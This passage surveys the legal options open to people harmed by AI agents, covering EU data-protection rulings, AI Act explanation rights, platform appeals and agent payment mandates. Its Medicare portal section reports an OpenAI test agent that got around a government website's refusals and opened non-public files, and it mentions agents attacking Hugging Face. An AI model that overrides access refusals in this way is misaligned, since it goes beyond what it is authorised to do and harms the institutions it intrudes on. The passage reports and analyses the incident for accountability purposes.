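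A sudden rise in challenges can come from a faulty monitor rather than from abuse. The monitor in the earlier example was right 95% of the time but still made 495 false charges a month, so the marketplace should have expected hundreds of justified challenges. Before raising fees or setting a cap, the marketplace should have somebody carefully review a random sample of the challenges. If most of them are justified, it needs to repair the monitor.

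## What can people affected by an AI agent do today?

A real person with a grievance against an AI agent has to use whatever the law and the companies involved offer, whereas the invented marketplace can set its own fees, deadlines and appeals. She also has to direct her complaint at a person or a company, because the law gives software no rights or duties of its own. For example, she could claim $20 from the owner of seller agent S, but not from S itself.

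The options for people affected by an AI agent depend mostly on what the agent did. The law helps most if a machine made a decision about them, such as refusing a loan. It helps much less if an agent bought the wrong thing or opened files it should not have opened.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The clearest right to contest a machine's decision is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quotes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), starts with a prohibition. A person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent.

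A company that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the company relies on a law instead, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Article 22(3) doesn't specify how a company must handle the challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) calls it "barely articulated", a phrase from the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban. Article 22(3) leaves open what evidence the person may see, who has to prove what, and whether the reviewer must be independent of whoever built the system. The GDPR does generally require an answer within a month, with up to two more months for complicated requests. If the answer is unsatisfactory, she can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court.

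The word "solely" excludes many cases. If a bank employee weighs a computer's recommendation and makes the decision herself, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest it. The GDPR protects only human beings, so if a marketplace's software suspends S, a sole trader who owns S may be able to use Article 22, but a company that owns S can't.

### Two rulings on credit scores

Automated decisions often pass through several firms, which makes it hard to know whom to challenge. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients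 made the actual decisions.

The German court hearing her case saw that if the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score automatically and lenders rely heavily on it (Boardman, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*). The duties in Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender. The same reasoning could apply to agents that act on each other's assessments. If a marketplace suspends every seller whom an outside firm's software rates as risky, the firm can't easily claim that it only supplied a rating.

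The woman complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. The ruling only interpreted the law, so the German court still had to decide her case.

The second ruling concerns what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Sending him the algorithm isn't enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell him how far the result would have changed with different data.

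That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which Huang and Grote consider an inefficient way to find errors. But the Court also requires the firm to explain which data it used, so an applicant could still find out that her income was recorded wrongly.

A firm can no longer refuse to give an explanation simply because it thinks doing so would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

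Before this ruling, lawyers argued about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The words "explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the question was badly framed, because the regulation's binding rights together required an explanation in practice. The Austrian ruling largely proves them right, since the Court based the explanation on the right of access to one's own data.

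The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" is hard to meet when its agent runs on a language model, because the model's stated reason may not be the real one. A company that passes that reason on to the customer may not have met the Court's standard, and the customer would have trouble finding out.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that Article 22 leaves out, because it applies even if a human being makes the decision on the basis of an AI system's output. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the affected person a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The two rights compare as follows:

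| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Solely automated | Based on an AI system's output, even if a person decides |
| Systems | Any, if the decision is significant for the person | High-risk systems listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Who answers | The company responsible for the data processing | The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system |
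| What the person gets | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | An explanation |

Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It would probably cover an agent that sorts job applications, but not one that dispatches parcels. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A legal commentary from AlgoSoc therefore argues that Article 86 may have a limited effect, "in the shadow" of the GDPR.

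A job applicant can use Article 86 to learn why an employer rejected her, but she needs other law, such as the ban on discrimination, to make the employer reconsider. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is "meaningful", although Article 86 doesn't mention challenging decisions.

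It is hard to say when the right begins. In 2025, an Austrian government manual for consumers gave the date as 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), then postponed much of the act. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amended timetable postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

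But the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections and don't apply until 2 December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 depends on this later date. A rejected applicant might claim that the right already applies because Annex III lists the system the employer used. Her reading is arguable, but an employer would almost certainly dispute it, so applicants can't count on the right before then.

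If an employer's system was already in use before that date, the act's rules for high-risk systems apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Two people rejected by similar software on the same day in 2028 could therefore have different rights, depending on when each system came onto the market.

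### The United Kingdom and India

The United Kingdom gives people a right similar to the GDPR's. It kept the regulation after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules let companies make solely automated decisions in more situations, but a company must tell the person about a significant decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a company can't avoid the rules by having a clerk approve every result without looking.

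India's data-protection act gives people less power to contest decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person can get a summary of her data and of how an organisation processes it. This might help her find a mistake, but it doesn't entitle her to have anyone reconsider a decision.

### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a more complete procedure. It applies when an online platform removes a post, hides a listing or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms. If the marketplace were a real platform in the EU and its software deleted one of S's listings, it would work like this:

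1. The marketplace sends S's owner a statement of reasons. It has to identify the law or the term that he supposedly broke, the facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools.
2. He has at least six months to complain to the marketplace, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on his complaint, and the marketplace may not leave it to software alone.
3. If he loses, he can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It normally decides within 90 days.
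4. He can go to court at any stage.

Somebody who reports a listing as illegal can also use the procedure to complain if the platform leaves it up. Both companies and individuals can use it, whether a person or a machine made the original decision. The smallest platforms are generally exempt.

The rules on fees favour the user. The independent body can charge them at most a nominal fee, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable costs. If they lose, they don't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must also, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones.

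The main weakness is that the independent body's decisions aren't binding. A platform has to engage with the body in good faith but may reject its decision, and the user then has to go to court.

According to the European Commission, users have challenged well over 100 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed about three in ten, which amounts to tens of millions of decisions. The share of all moderation decisions that are wrong may be lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Far fewer disputes reach the independent bodies.

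The procedure might not cover the dispute between S and B. The $20 fee is for late dispatch rather than for anything the seller posted, so it probably falls outside these provisions. The owner would then have to rely on his contract with the marketplace.

### When the agent did something other than decide

All of these rights apply to decisions about a person or about what she posted. But an agent can do harm without making such a decision, for example by giving a customer false information, deleting a stranger's files or flooding a small website with requests. The person harmed then has no decision to challenge and has to rely on the ordinary law on contracts, negligence, defective products or crime.

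Ordinary law can work quite well when the injured person is a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused him the refund. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

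He had a screenshot of the conversation, he knew which company to blame, and the tribunal was cheap. A stranger harmed by an unidentified agent has none of these advantages and may not even know that an agent was involved.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim for harm caused by defective software. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some complicated cases they can presume that the product was defective. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a business that loses sales because of somebody's agent can't use it.

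The AI Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the act. The authority may investigate, but it doesn't compensate the person who complained.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The site refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent got around the refusals.

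According to OpenAI, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is more interesting for how long it took anyone to bring a charge. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November:

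| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's staff notice the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. |
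| 24 September | The government makes it public. |
| 6 October | A parliamentary hearing takes place. |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents. |

**Which norm did the agent break?** The portal's refusals were technical barriers, and the failure of a barrier doesn't settle what the agent was allowed to do. Treating a website's refusal as a prohibition requires a counts-as rule. Most people would accept this one, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did when he complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Australian criminal law also forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offence requires a person who intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is true, it may be hard to convict anybody, even though everyone agrees that the access was unauthorised.

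OpenAI may also have broken a norm by waiting about a month to report what it had found. Albanese called the delay "way too long". In his reported criticism, he appealed to an expectation of prompt warning, not to a legal deadline. This charge would have been much easier to prove if a norm had required AI companies to report such an incident within, say, 72 hours of discovering it.

**Who could detect it?** Services Australia could have detected the incident, but its systems didn't. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would look into why. OpenAI found the incident only by searching records of billions of test and training runs, after its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July prompted a review. So the company responsible for the agent also had the best evidence against it. If OpenAI had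 kept no records or had decided to say nothing, the Australian government might never have learned that it had grounds for complaint.

The government also depended on OpenAI for much of what it knew about the agent's conduct. In September, Marles said that the agent's visits to three other official websites appeared to have been "entirely normal", and that it had accessed only public information. One of these sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute. Both accounts may be accurate about what the agent obtained, but trying to get data it wasn't entitled to is not normal. An early finding that clears an agent should therefore be provisional until somebody has checked the full record.

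OpenAI had to answer for the agent's conduct as its principal. Albanese took the matter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which most victims could not do. OpenAI sent its first notice to a public mailbox meant for outsiders' security tips, although the notice concerned its own agent's conduct. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* criticises OpenAI for using that mailbox.

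While the government was demanding an explanation from OpenAI, Parliament could demand one from the government for its handling of the complaint. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The public knows this because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents and the minister for government services released them.

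**What remedy was available?** The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began a forensic investigation with the national signals intelligence agency. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. Nearly all of these steps are meant to prevent a repeat. TechRadar reports that Albanese warned of legal consequences, but the measures reported by the start of December included no fine and no compensation.

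An ordinary Australian could do very little about the incident beyond writing to her member of parliament. The agent made no decision about her, apparently took none of her personal data and caused her no loss that she could prove. Even if Australia had adopted the GDPR in full, the right to contest automated decisions would not have helped, because the incident was an intrusion that harmed an institution.

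### Purchases and payments by agents

People are more likely to have a dispute with their own shopping agent than with an agent that breaks into a government website. Suppose B's owner asks her agent to find running shoes in size 42 for under $120. It buys an orange pair for $115, and she hates orange. She could complain to the shop, her bank or the company that provides the agent.

The companies building these services have mostly directed such complaints to the shop and the bank. In 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a user buy something within a chat. The shop remains the seller under the protocol, so it accepts or declines the order, charges the customer, and handles delivery and returns as it would for any other sale.

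Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, focuses on evidence of what the user authorised. She uses a cryptographic key to sign a digital statement called a mandate. If she is present for the purchase, she approves the specific basket. If the agent will buy something while she is away, she signs her instructions beforehand, including conditions such as a price limit. In a dispute, the bank or card network can compare the mandate with what the agent bought.

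A mandate is close to a formal norm, since it records what the agent may do and under which conditions. It settles some disputes easily:

| What the agent bought | What the mandate shows |
|---|---|
| Size 42 for $150 | The agent exceeded the price limit. |
| Size 41 for $115 | The agent bought the wrong size. |
| Size 42 for $115, in orange | The agent complied. |
| Size 42 for $115, but the shop sent size 40 | The agent complied, and the shop made the mistake. |

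The third row shows a case where mandates can hurt the user. Her signature proves that she authorised the purchase, and the mandate doesn't mention colour. She might say that any sensible assistant would have asked about it, but a bank comparing the mandate with the receipt would find no violation. Before agents used signed mandates, she could at least have argued about what she had told the assistant.

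The usual protection against card fraud may not help her either. Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. But under American rules on electronic transfers, a payment usually counts as authorised if she gave the person who made it access to her account. Regulators wrote these rules with dishonest relatives and employees in mind, and it is unsettled how they apply to a program that misunderstood its instructions.

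In the EU she has a simpler option. Consumers can cancel most online purchases, such as shoes, within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. She doesn't need to prove what the agent did wrong or whose fault it was. The exceptions include concert tickets and hotel bookings for particular dates, which people might want an agent to book. For those she has to show that somebody broke a promise, and her best evidence may be in logs that the agent's provider keeps.

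### Who decides these disputes

No deployed service is publicly known to settle disputes about agents by applying formal norms or by computing which arguments stand. Ioannou and Michael's arbitrator is only a prototype, and the American Arbitration Association's system needs a human arbitrator's approval. Google's mandates serve only as evidence for whoever handles the dispute.

People affected by an AI agent rely on ordinary institutions instead. A shop's customer service decides whether to accept a return, and a card network's rules determine who bears the cost of a disputed payment. Platform staff review moderation decisions with a lot of help from software. Regulators and courts handle other disputes, but slowly.

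Some of this is also a legal requirement. The Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from handling complaints with software alone, and the GDPR guarantees human intervention in the decisions that Article 22(3) covers. Even with a perfect argumentation program, a European company would still need people to hear these complaints. The program could show both sides which fact or rule they disagree about, which most complaint forms don't do.
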